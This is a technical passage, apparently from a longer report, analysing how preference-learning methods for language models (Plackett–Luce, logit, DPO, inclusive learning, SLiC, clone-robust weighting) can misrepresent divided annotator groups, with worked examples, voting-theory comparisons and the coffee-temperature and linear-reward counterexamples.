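| Full ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 1/2 |

The second pick explains the overshoot. After a member of group 2 picks c, only a and b remain, so the next pick carries no information about the categories. After a member of group 1 picks a or b, one response from each category remains, and that person picks category 1 again. The Plackett–Luce model counts this as a second win for category 1, although both picks reflect the same person's preference.

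As a result, the Plackett–Luce model can also favor the smaller group, but under the opposite conditions. In the three-response example, category 1 gets the higher reward whenever group 1 makes up more than 44% of annotators. At 45%, most annotators want category 2, but category 1 still gets the higher reward because it supplies two of the three responses. Being common in the choice set therefore hurts a category when annotators pick only the best response, but helps it when the model is fit to whole rankings.

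Partial rankings fall between naming only a favorite and ranking every response. In a set with three responses from category 1 and one from category 2, category 1 needs the support of more than 75% of annotators to come out ahead if they name only their favorite, 56% if they name their top two in order, and 41% if they rank all four.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that if the Plackett–Luce model describes the annotators, splitting full rankings into pairs and fitting the model to the full rankings both converge to the true reward, and fitting the full rankings uses the data more efficiently. In the dichotomy model the two methods converge to different answers, 2/3 and 1/2, and splitting into pairs, the less efficient method, agrees with direct comparisons. Such a gap in a large dataset would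 suggest that the annotators do not fit the Plackett–Luce model.

Splitting rankings into pairs is not always safe either, as statisticians knew before RLHF. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), extracting every available pair from partial rankings and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that persists however much data is collected.

Developers can also fix this by balancing the choice set. If it contains two responses from each category, the ln(m/n) term is zero and even a best-of-four question gives the right gap. But developers would have to know the categories in advance. In principle, annotators' choices can help reveal the groups, since *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that some choice formats let developers estimate two groups' scores separately.

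### Where developers use larger choice sets

Zhu and colleagues describe how the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, asked annotators to rank several responses and trained on all the resulting pairs. This is one of the safe methods in the dichotomy model. Xu and colleagues point to riskier data from software that suggests several replies to a customer-service agent and learns from the one the agent sends. The other replies are not ranked.

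Some recent work uses best-of-several choices because they improve benchmark results. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, argue that reducing richer feedback to pairs discards information. They generalize DPO to learn from a single best choice or from a ranked list of the top few. One version applies the logit model to the single best choice, the combination that Proposition 5 covers.

They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the version trained on best choices won 48% of the time and standard DPO won 40%. Longer answers may explain most of that advantage, because both versions won about 41% of the time after a correction for length. DPO trained on all the pairs implied by a top-two ranking did worse than standard DPO on every test.

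These results could lead developers to stop splitting rankings into pairs, which would be a mistake if their annotators were divided. Tang and Feng did not test that case. Their labels came from a single reward model, which gives each response one score, so there were no opposing groups to split the vote.

Their best results came from a different choice model, Mallows-RMJ, which uses the order of the responses but not the size of the score gaps. When each annotator picks one response, the fitted order is the one that puts the fewest responses above the annotators' picks on average. In the three-response example, this order still puts the smaller group's response, c, first, because that leaves an average of 0.9 responses above the annotator's pick, compared with 1.1 if c is last.

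*STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, also trains on one preferred response against several others. It starts from the Plackett–Luce model but keeps only the first pick, which reduces it to the logit model. Other projects keep the full ranking. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies the Plackett–Luce version of DPO to ranked video captions, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) extends ranked training to other penalties for departing from the base policy.

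Models can produce full rankings cheaply, while people find the task tiring. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three to five images of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task. They trained reward models on the same rankings, either with the Plackett–Luce model or by splitting the rankings into all pairs. In two of the three tasks, one of these methods had the highest success rate among the preference-based methods. One model did all the ranking, so this experiment did not test divided annotators either.

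The clearest recent example with human annotators is Community Alignment, an open dataset built at Meta (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). For this dataset, 3,603 annotators in five countries picked their favorites from sets of four responses. In a separate survey, 15,000 people also picked the best of four.

The researchers wanted the dataset to capture disagreements that ordinary sampling misses. When models produced four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for four responses representing diverse values raised this to 60%, so many more sets were mixed.

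But a mixed set can still contain more of one kind of response than the other. If three of the four responses reflect secular values and one reflects traditional values, secular annotators must make up more than 75% of the total to win under the logit model. With two responses of each kind, any majority is enough. Developers who train on best-of-four data therefore need to check how many responses of each kind annotators saw, as well as which ones they picked.

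It is unclear how much this affects the most widely used models. These papers show that best-of-several data and methods for training on it are available, but not that any leading company fits a logit model to such choices from divided annotators.

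## When the policy copies choice frequencies, the number of wordings matters

Standard RLHF with pairwise questions produces a policy whose output comes almost entirely from the category the larger group prefers. Inclusive learning aims instead to match the proportions of people's preferences, so if 60% prefer one category and 40% prefer the other, the policy should produce them in those proportions. Xu and colleagues, three of whom (out of six) had themselves proposed inclusive learning earlier in 2023, show that it can miss this goal badly even with ordinary pairwise comparisons.

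### Copying the split one response at a time

Inclusive learning has no separate reward model. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it, ln π(y). With this reward, the logit model becomes

P(a chosen from S) = π(a) / [sum of π(y) over all y in S]

If the policy produces response a three times as often as response b, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers a to b is 75%. Training adjusts the policy to fit these predictions to the recorded choices, with the usual penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty does not grow with the dataset, so enough recorded choices will outweigh it.

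The trouble is that annotators compare single responses, while each group cares about a whole category. Suppose category 1 contains 10 wordings and category 2 contains n, and let q be category 1's share of the output. If all wordings within a category are equally likely, each one in category 1 has probability q/10 and each one in category 2 has probability (1 − q)/n. With groups of 60% and 40%, the best fit to the mixed pairs requires

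(q/10) / [(1 − q)/n] = 3/2

which gives

q = 15/(15 + n)

With 10 wordings in each category, category 1 gets 60% of the output, as intended. Its share falls to 13% when category 2 has 100 wordings and to 1.5% when it has 1,000. Category 1 loses its majority once category 2 has more than 15 wordings, although 60% of annotators still prefer category 1 in every mixed pair.

Xu and colleagues assume that the policy treats all wordings in a category alike. Fitting the policy to enough comparisons would produce this anyway, because annotators choose at random between two wordings from the same category. The policy's predictions match those choices only if it makes the two wordings equally likely.

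The cause is again independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under inclusive learning, the policy produces each response as often as the logit model predicts people would choose it if they were offered every possible response at once. In the earlier example with pets, inclusive learning would produce "dog", "cat" and "feline" a third of the time each, although half of the population likes dogs.

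If annotators chose from the full list of wordings, inclusive learning would return the correct 60/40 split for any n. Larger choice sets can therefore help this method, although they can reverse the ranking in standard training. For example, if category 2 has 100 wordings, category 1's share of the output would be 13% with pairs, but 31% if each question offered one response from category 1 and three from category 2.

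Proposition 6 extends the failure to choice sets of any size from two upward. If the number of category 1 wordings stays fixed while the number of category 2 wordings grows without limit, category 1's share of the output falls to zero, with a probability that approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

With β = 1 and a smaller group 2, the proof needs only three choices of category 2 and two of category 1 in mixed sets. When category 2 is huge, each of its wordings is extremely rare. Choosing one of them over a category 1 response therefore adds a great deal to the loss, unless the category 1 responses are very rare too.

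The penalty does little to protect category 1's share at realistic sizes. In an example with 100 comparisons, 32 of them mixed and split 60/40, category 2 has 100 wordings. The base policy produces category 1 responses 80% of the time, but the penalty at β = 1 raises their share only from 13.0% to 13.6%.

### Sequence likelihood calibration

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also trains the policy directly on its own probabilities, but it uses a margin δ that the developer chooses. Apart from the penalty for departing from the base policy, the loss on each pair is

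max(0, δ − ln[π(chosen)/π(rejected)])

This is zero once the chosen response is at least e^δ times as likely as the rejected one.

Unlike inclusive learning, SLiC does not copy the annotators' split even for single responses. Making category 1's wordings slightly more likely lowers the loss on the 60% of mixed pairs that category 1 won and raises it on the other 40%. The total loss keeps falling until each category 1 wording is e^δ times as likely as each category 2 wording, at which point the loss on the pairs that category 1 won reaches zero. These odds would be the same with a majority of 51% or 99%.

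The number of wordings still matters, because these are odds between single responses. With 10 wordings in category 1, its share of the output is

q = 10e^δ / (10e^δ + n)

Proposition 7 states the same limit for SLiC as Proposition 6 does for inclusive learning, but only for pairs. Xu and colleagues add that contrastive preference learning, another related method, also has these faults.

### Why long answers might gain

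Xu and colleagues infer that both methods would push real language models toward long answers. They imagine a prompt with two ideas for a response, one that takes about ten words to express and one that takes about a thousand. There are far more ways to word the long idea, so both methods would favor it even if 60% of people prefer the short one.

The number of wordings grows very quickly with length. If one word in ten has an interchangeable synonym, a ten-word answer has two versions and a thousand-word answer has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Under either formula, the policy would almost never output the short idea.

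The paper does not test this prediction, which assumes that the policy generalizes from the few wordings that annotators compare to all the equivalent wordings they never see. A large model could instead fit the data by making the particular long answers in the dataset much more likely. The number of wordings in the dataset would then matter more than the number that could exist, and the bias would be much smaller. Longer output after training would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because annotators may simply like longer answers. A better test would be to train one model with inclusive learning and another with DPO on the same choices, and compare the lengths of their outputs.

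### Why DPO escapes

DPO's loss also contains the policy's probabilities, but it divides each one by the base policy's probability for the same response. Suppose the base policy produces category 2 20% of the time. Each of its n wordings then has a base probability of 0.2/n and a tuned probability of (1 − q)/n. The ratio is (1 − q)/0.2, and n has cancelled. At β = 1, the best fit to the annotators' choices requires

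(q/0.8) / [(1 − q)/0.2] = 3/2

so category 1 gets 86% of the output, as in standard RLHF. The table compares the three methods' best fits, with a margin of 1 for SLiC and 10 wordings in category 1:

| Wordings in category 2 | Inclusive learning | SLiC, δ = 1 | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 86% |

DPO depends on the base policy's mix instead. The number of wordings can still matter indirectly if the base policy produces a category more often because it can be worded in more ways. DPO isn't designed to produce a 60/40 split either, so its stable 86% is no closer to the goal of inclusive learning than SLiC's 73%.

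### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

In the dichotomy model, near-duplicates don't distort the standard reward fit as long as annotators compare pairs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) uses descriptions of Paris to show that they can distort it when there are three kinds of response.

In their example, 40% of annotators like romance best, then art, then food. Another 30% prefer food, then romance, then art, and the remaining 30% prefer art, then food, then romance. If everyone follows these preferences, romance beats art with 70% of the vote, art beats food with 70%, and food beats romance with 60%.

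The standard fit ranks responses by average win rate, so a response's rank depends on which opponents are common. Now add descriptions that focus on restaurants, which annotators value just as they value food. Counting a comparison within a topic as a tie, the average win rates become:

| Topic | Romance, art and food | Restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Art | 50.0% | 55.0% |
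| Food | 46.7% | 47.5% |

Art overtakes romance because it now has two weak opponents, while romance has two strong ones. No annotator has changed their mind about either.

Procaccia and colleagues' requirement, robustness to approximate clones, rules this out. For any tolerance, however small, there must be a distance within which a new response can be added near an existing one without changing any existing score by more than the tolerance. The two similar responses must also get scores within the tolerance of each other. The definition assumes that the dataset reproduces the population's pairwise votes exactly, so it ignores sampling error.

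Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-duplicates are harder to remove. Halpern and colleagues argue that generated text is especially prone to near-duplicates. A language model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, and each answer appears in many paraphrases, orders and lengths. How many variants of an answer reach the annotators depends partly on how developers sample and filter responses, which is not evidence of what people prefer.

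One could defend the standard fit when the comparison data reflect what the model normally produces, because a common response is then a relevant opponent. If the base policy talks about food half the time, for example, a developer may want to know what would improve on food. But developers often mix responses from several models or ask for variety on purpose.

### Counting crowded responses less

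Procaccia and colleagues fix the problem by giving each response a weight. They first represent responses as points in a space, using an embedding (a list of numbers that a model computes from a text). A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The loss on a comparison between a and b is then multiplied by both weights:

loss on the pair = −w(a) × w(b) × ln P(chosen response preferred)

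The full method also adds a small penalty for large scores, to guarantee that a best fit exists.

In a simple example, they place three responses at corners of a square with sides of length 1. The responses at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) has 0.25. Adding a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the near-duplicate about 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. This increase shrinks as the near-duplicate moves closer to the original.

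In the Paris example, the weighted fit would ideally make food and restaurants share the weight that food had before. The win rates would then match the first column of the table, and romance would still rank first. When the responses are spread evenly through the space, all weights are equal and the method gives the same scores as the standard fit.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators. They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. They drew the topics of each pair at random from romance, art and food for the first dataset, and added restaurants for the second. They then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs.

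With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the first dataset and art on the second, as expected from the win rates. With the weighted fit, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. This is encouraging because the theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, but here each description was new and appeared in only one comparison.

The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. It used no human annotators, and the researchers chose a population in which one extra topic is enough to change the winner. They also told the model which topic to write about, and they acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might mix the topics and not divide so sharply.

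Deciding which responses count as similar is a harder problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, measure of distance and space of possible responses. In the Paris experiment, the space they mainly used was a cube with one dimension for each number in the embedding. Much of that cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer, so they also tried a space closer to the observed descriptions and got similar results.

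Political commentary could be more difficult. An article supporting a tax and one opposing it might use nearly the same words and so have similar embeddings. The weighted fit would treat them as partial duplicates and count both less. It could also give extra weight to a short and a long version of the same argument if their embeddings were far apart. The proof assumes that each annotator's reward changes gradually with embedding distance, which would poorly describe readers who love one of the tax articles and reject the other.

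The method is also designed for pairs of responses, and it does not correct the reversal that occurs when annotators pick the best of several responses and developers fit a logit model.

### Voting rules that resist clones

Elections have the same problem. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary and ran as an independent against the Republican nominee, Joe Dunne. Together they received nearly 60% of the vote, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923.

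In voting theory, candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or whether any other candidate does. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, has this property. So do Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, which both use the margins of head-to-head votes. All three need voters to rank the candidates or compare every pair, which is much more data than developers usually collect about any one set of responses.

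Even these rules may choose the wrong member of a group. In a 12-voter example from Berker and colleagues, instant-runoff voting elects the same candidate whether or not a clone also runs, even though nine of the voters prefer the clone. A stricter property, composition consistency, requires a rule to pick the best group and then the best candidate within it. The researchers identify a version of Ranked Pairs that has this property and give a general way to add it to other rules. For a language model, composition consistency would mean choosing the best kind of answer and then the best wording of it.

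Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves that with four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method can all fail even if only a tiny fraction of voters rank another candidate between the two near-clones. One example in the proof has 405 voters, only four of whom place anyone between candidates a and b. Under instant-runoff voting, a wins if both run, but if either withdraws, a third candidate, d, beats the remaining one by 203 votes to 202.

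The narrow margin suggests that such failures may be uncommon in practice. The weighted reward fit keeps changes in scores small, but it cannot stop two nearly tied responses from swapping ranks. When β is small, such a swap could change most of the policy's output.

Delemazure also measured how often near-clones matter, using 2,581 votes from an experiment on group deliberation. In each vote, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarize the group's opinions. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the votes, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. The table gives the share of cases in which removing one of two similar statements left the result essentially unchanged:

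| Voting rule | Exact clones | One of five voters separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 100% | 85% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% |
| Most first places | 91% | 73% |

The Borda count ranks statements by average win rate, as the standard reward fit does. It therefore failed in 29% of cases with near-clones, about twice as often as instant-runoff voting. Each electorate here had only five voters, so these rates may overstate the problem for large groups of annotators. In 1,070 Scottish local elections, where hundreds or thousands of people voted, the Borda count failed for 16% of near-clones and instant-runoff voting failed for 6%.

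## How training can serve neither group

In the dichotomy model, every response belongs to one group's preferred category or the other's, so anything the policy produces pleases one group. Training can fail both groups only when some responses lie outside both categories, and real prompts usually allow many such responses. A language model asked about a proposed tax can argue for or against it, but it can also summarize both sides, change the subject or decline to answer.

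In the dichotomy model, enough pairwise comparisons always favor the larger group. But when annotators also compare other kinds of response, still two at a time, the majority's favorite can win every head-to-head vote without receiving the highest reward.

### Ranking by average win rate

In the dichotomy model, the fitted scores reproduce the vote on every pair. With more kinds of response, often no set of scores can do that, but the fitted scores still rank responses by average win rate, as the Borda count does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the ranking result for unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

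The proof is short. Let w(y) be the chance that response y beats an opponent z drawn at random from the responses being compared, counting y against itself as a tie. Raising the score r(y) slightly changes the Bradley–Terry loss in proportion to

[average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))] − w(y)

where σ is the logistic function. At the best fit this must be zero for every response, so the predicted win rate equals the actual one. Now define f(t) as the average of σ(t − r(z)) over opponents. Then w(y) = f(r(y)) for every y. Since f is the same function for all responses and always increases, a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

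Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that annotators see every pair equally often. The version above, from Halpern and colleagues, works for any mix of opponents.

Take four responses, A, B, C and D. Group 1, with 60% of annotators, ranks them A, C, D, B. Group 2, with the other 40%, ranks them B, C, D, A. Each group has a favorite that the other group puts last, and both agree that C is better than D. If annotators see every pair equally often, the votes are:

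| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 60% | – | 100% | 67% |
| D | 40% | 60% | 0% | – | 33% |

A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so it is the majority winner. C still has a higher average vote share because it beats D unanimously, and the fit gives C a score about 0.22 above A's. If the base policy produces the four responses equally often, the tuned policy produces C 39% of the time and A 31% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it produces C 90% of the time and A, group 1's favorite, only 10%, while group 2's favorite practically disappears.

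D decides the result, although nobody ranks it above third. Without D, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but C wins only 50%, and the policy learns A. In general, if the responses appear with shares a, b, c and d, the difference between the two win rates is

w(C) − w(A) = 0.4d − 0.1(a + c)

so C comes first when d is greater than (a + c)/4. If A, B and C are equally common, D needs to make up only a seventh of the responses.

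With equal sampling, A's win rate equals group 1's share of the annotators, while C's is two thirds however the groups divide. A therefore comes first only if group 1's majority exceeds two thirds. Adding another response that both groups rank just below C raises that threshold to 75%, and adding a third raises it to 80%. Developers who sample many mediocre versions of a middling answer could therefore cause the best of them to outrank a large majority's favorite.

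Pairwise comparisons are therefore not safe in general, but two of the earlier remedies work here. If developers keep only the majority's preference on each pair, A comes first because it wins all three of its pairwise votes. Voting rules that resist clones also choose A, since everyone ranks C and D next to each other. Clone-robust fitting is less certain to help, because it needs C and D to be close together in its embedding, and they might differ a good deal.

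Collecting new comparisons after training can also help. After one round at β = 0.1, D makes up only about 0.002% of the output. If annotators then compare responses from the tuned policy, they mostly see A and C, and A leads by about 0.41. A second round of training, with the penalty measured from the tuned policy, raises A from 10% of the output to about 87%.

### A fair compromise or a bland answer

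Whether C is a bad outcome depends on how much people like it, which the rankings don't measure. Suppose everyone values their favorite at 1 and the other group's favorite at 0. If both groups value C at 0.9, perhaps because it is a fair summary of the arguments for and against the tax, then always producing C gives an average value of 0.9. Always producing A gives an average of 0.6, because the other group gets a response it values at 0.

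If both groups value C at 0.05, the average drops from 0.6 to 0.05. C might now be a polite refusal to discuss the tax, and D a rambling one. Each group finds a refusal slightly less annoying than an article for the other side. The rankings, comparisons, reward and tuned policy are all the same as before. Only the second case is perverse in the sense that training pushes the policy toward something neither group likes.

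More data of the same kind would not separate the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. They also explain that the win rate instead measures the share of other responses that each annotator likes less, averaged over annotators. C beats two of its three rivals in everybody's ranking, so its win rate is two thirds whether people enjoy it or barely tolerate it.

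The fit can get the order wrong even when the majority and the average value agree on every pair, as the same paper proves. Suppose that, in the example with four responses, both groups value C at 0.55 and D at 0.5. The average values are then 0.6 for A, 0.55 for C, 0.5 for D and 0.4 for B. In every pair, most annotators prefer the response with the higher average, but the fit puts C first instead of A.

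Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the compromise looks more attractive. They numbered responses from 0 to 1. Everyone valued a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, a hidden variable, which could stand for an annotator's group, made the value either twice the number or zero with equal probability, so the average value still equaled the number. The learned scores instead followed the win rate, which rises to 0.9 for responses just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and recovers only to 0.55 at 1. They therefore ranked a response that everyone values at nearly 0.8 above one that half of people value at 2 and the other half at nothing. Many people would also choose the safer response, despite its lower average value.

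Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Defenders of the Borda count see this as its merit because it selects answers that no group strongly objects to. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. Either description could fit C. To find out which applies, a developer has to ask annotators how good C is or have them compare it with a response whose value to each group is already known.

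### Lukewarm coffee

A policy can also serve neither group when it copies choice frequencies, as inclusive learning does. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this by simulating two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. The simulation repeatedly picks one annotator at random, serves two coffees at random temperatures and records which coffee the annotator prefers, but not which annotator chose.

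Temperatures run from −10 to 10 in arbitrary units. The iced coffee lover makes 40% of the choices and has a narrow range of favorites centered on −2.5. The hot coffee lover makes the other 60% and has a wider range centered on 2.5. Each picks a temperature with probability proportional to its weight in their own preference distribution. The researchers then fitted a policy with the reward that inclusive learning uses. The policy samples temperatures in proportion to exp(reward), as standard RLHF does at β = 1 if the base policy produces all temperatures equally often.

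The fitted policy serves lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys. Diverse tastes alone do not cause this. A companion experiment simulated a single annotator who likes both iced and hot coffee, with the same two peaks and weights, and a reward model fitted to 32,768 of this annotator's choices recovered both peaks.

The difference is in how often lukewarm coffee wins its comparisons. A person who likes both extremes would choose hot coffee at 2.5 over lukewarm coffee at 0 about 96% of the time, and iced coffee at −2.5 over lukewarm about 98% of the time. With two separate annotators, hot beats lukewarm only 57% of the time, because the annotator who loves iced coffee always picks the cooler cup. Iced beats lukewarm only 40% of the time. A policy that reproduced these last two results would serve lukewarm coffee 1.5 times as often as iced and about three quarters as often as hot.

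A simplified calculation covers the whole scale. Suppose each annotator always picks the temperature nearer to their peak. An annotator with a peak at μ then prefers x to every temperature further than |x − μ| from the peak. Near the middle of the scale, x therefore wins a share 1 − |x − μ|/10 of that person's comparisons. Between the two peaks, the average win rate is

0.6 × (0.75 + 0.1x) + 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.1x) = 0.75 + 0.02x

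The win rate is 0.70 at the iced peak, 0.75 in the middle and 0.80 at the hot peak. It changes little between the peaks because moving toward hot coffee pleases one annotator about as much as it annoys the other. Just outside the peaks, it falls five times as fast as it changes between them, because both annotators dislike moving further out. This creates a broad plateau, and a policy that samples in proportion to exp(reward) spreads its output across it. By the win rate theorem, the policy must serve coffee at 0 more often than coffee at −2.5.

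In this simplified version, the reward is still highest at 2.5, the majority's favorite temperature. A policy trained with a weak penalty would serve hot coffee, just as it favors the larger group in the dichotomy model. So the lukewarm result comes partly, but not entirely, from the training objective. In the original experiment, the lover of hot coffee has only weak preferences among temperatures close to 2.5, while the lover of iced coffee firmly prefers every reduction. With their actual choice probabilities, the maximum moves to about 1.3, so even a policy that only maximized reward would serve coffee cooler than the majority's favorite and far too warm for the minority.

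The result here also depends on which temperatures are compared. Many of the temperatures in the experiment are far from what either annotator likes, so any coffee near the middle easily beats them. If annotators compared only temperatures between the two peaks, the win rate would be 0.5 + 0.04x, which is twice as steep. Including the bad temperatures therefore helps the lukewarm coffee in much the same way that including D helps C.

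### Short and long sentences

Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with small language models. They trained one model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and used the two as annotators. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths under 50 tokens, supplied 32,768 pairs to compare. For each pair, the researchers picked one annotator at random and recorded its choice.

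An annotator that simply favored the more probable sentence would usually pick the shorter one. Even the model trained on long sentences would choose a short sentence over a long one 97% of the time. The researchers therefore raised each sentence's probability to the power 1/length, which cut that figure to 5%.

After training on the mixed choices, the third model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model did. As in the coffee example, the researchers also built a single annotator model that favored both short and long sentences. A model trained on its choices learned to produce short and long sentences and avoid medium-length ones.

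The paper reports how often each annotator preferred one length to another. When these votes are pooled, short beats medium with 60%, medium beats long with 57%, and short beats long with 53%. A policy that copies choice frequencies keeps producing medium sentences, even though short ones are the pooled favorite, because all the votes are near 50%.

Both experiments are deliberately artificial. The annotators are probability distributions, their tastes do not overlap, and the scale is continuous, so there is always a middle option. The language models were small even for 2023. Political arguments may not have a middle option, since combining half an argument for a tax with half an argument against it may produce nothing coherent. But length, tone and level of detail do vary continuously, and annotators could easily differ on them.

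### A reward model too simple for both groups

So far the reward model could give each response any score. Real reward models have to score responses that no annotator has seen, so they calculate the score from features of the text. This can cause a plainer kind of failure, in which the model scores one response above another that every annotator prefers.

If every annotator prefers response x to response y, the reward model should score x higher. An unrestricted fit always does this on the responses it was fitted to. Response x beats every third response at least as often as y does, and it also beats y, so it has a higher average win rate and therefore a higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear reward can break this rule of unanimity, which economists call Pareto optimality. A linear reward is a sum, with fixed weights,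 of numbers that describe the response. Developers get one when they freeze a language model's internal representation of the text and train only a final layer on top.

Articles about the tax show how this can happen. Each article has two scores, one for how strongly it supports the tax and one for how well it is sourced. Group 1 gives support a weight of 1 and sourcing a weight of 3. Group 2 opposes the tax and does not care about sourcing, so it gives support a weight of −1 and sourcing a weight of 0. The groups again make up 60% and 40% of annotators, who compare every pair among W, X and Y but have not yet seen Z.

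| Article | Support | Sourcing | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.54 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.27 |

Group 1 ranks the three compared articles W, X, Y, and group 2 ranks them in reverse. The scores that best fit those votes are evenly spaced, 0.27 apart. The articles' support for the tax is evenly spaced too, so the linear model fits these scores exactly by giving support a weight of 0.27 and sourcing, the feature group 1 cares about most, a weight of zero.

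Now the language model writes Z, a well-sourced article against the tax. Group 1 prefers it to Y for the sources, and group 2 prefers it for the conclusion. Z still gets a lower reward than Y, because the reward depends only on the conclusion and the majority prefers Y's. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of Y against Z by about 15. This is perverse by either group's standard, since no annotator would have ranked Y above Z.

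Asking annotators to compare Z with the other three articles would fix the example, but Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail even when every annotator has ranked every response in question. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. It also holds when each annotator's ranking follows a linear reward, so that the model can represent any one annotator.

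The proof starts with three responses placed like W, X and Y and adds a near-copy of each. The copy of Y has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, so both groups prefer it to Y. Because the copy is so close to Y, any reasonable weights predict a nearly even vote between the two, and changing the weights hardly affects that part of the loss. So the other comparisons determine the weights, and those weights rank the copy below Y.

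A small error in the published proof gives the first group equal weights on the two features, which would make that group prefer the original to its copy. A larger weight on the second feature, such as the 3 in the table, fixes this. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) also notes that the proof contains a wrong value and that the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

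More seriously, the proof does not show much harm. The two responses are almost identical, and the gap between their scores shrinks as the responses become more similar, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference to annotators. The example with Z suggests that larger mistakes are more likely on responses unlike those in the training data.

### Where the fit spends its effort

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to disagreement keeping the total weight on features small. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalizes a large score gap in either direction, because a large gap makes some of the recorded choices very unlikely under the model. Training gives most of the limited weight to features that vary often or by a large amount in the comparisons. The resulting scores can therefore fail to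 reflect a unanimous preference if it depends on a feature that rarely varies.

The failure can also occur without any disagreement. If the size of the weights is limited, a linear reward can contradict the preferences of a single, consistent annotator. In one example, the annotator cares mainly about the second feature. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in the first feature, and the third involves tiny differences in both. The fit puts nearly all its weight on the first feature and gets the third comparison wrong.

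Unanimity can fail even with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with suitably limited weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. In both cases, it can fail with only three annotators, two of whom share the same ranking.

The counterexamples get larger as the models get more flexible. The polynomial counterexample needs four responses at degree 1 and 112 at degree 10, and the network counterexample needs 27 at width 2 and 1,683 at width 10. Modern reward models have many layers and billions of parameters, and developers often train the internal representation as well as the final layer. The theorems do not cover such models, but they show that adding some capacity does not guarantee that training will succeed, since each larger model can fail on its own set of responses.

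Changing the comparisons is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same size and point equally often in every direction. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this symmetry gives no feature an advantage in the data, so the fitted weights point in the same direction as the average of the annotators' weights, after each annotator's weights are scaled to the same overall size. A response that every annotator prefers to another therefore gets a higher score.

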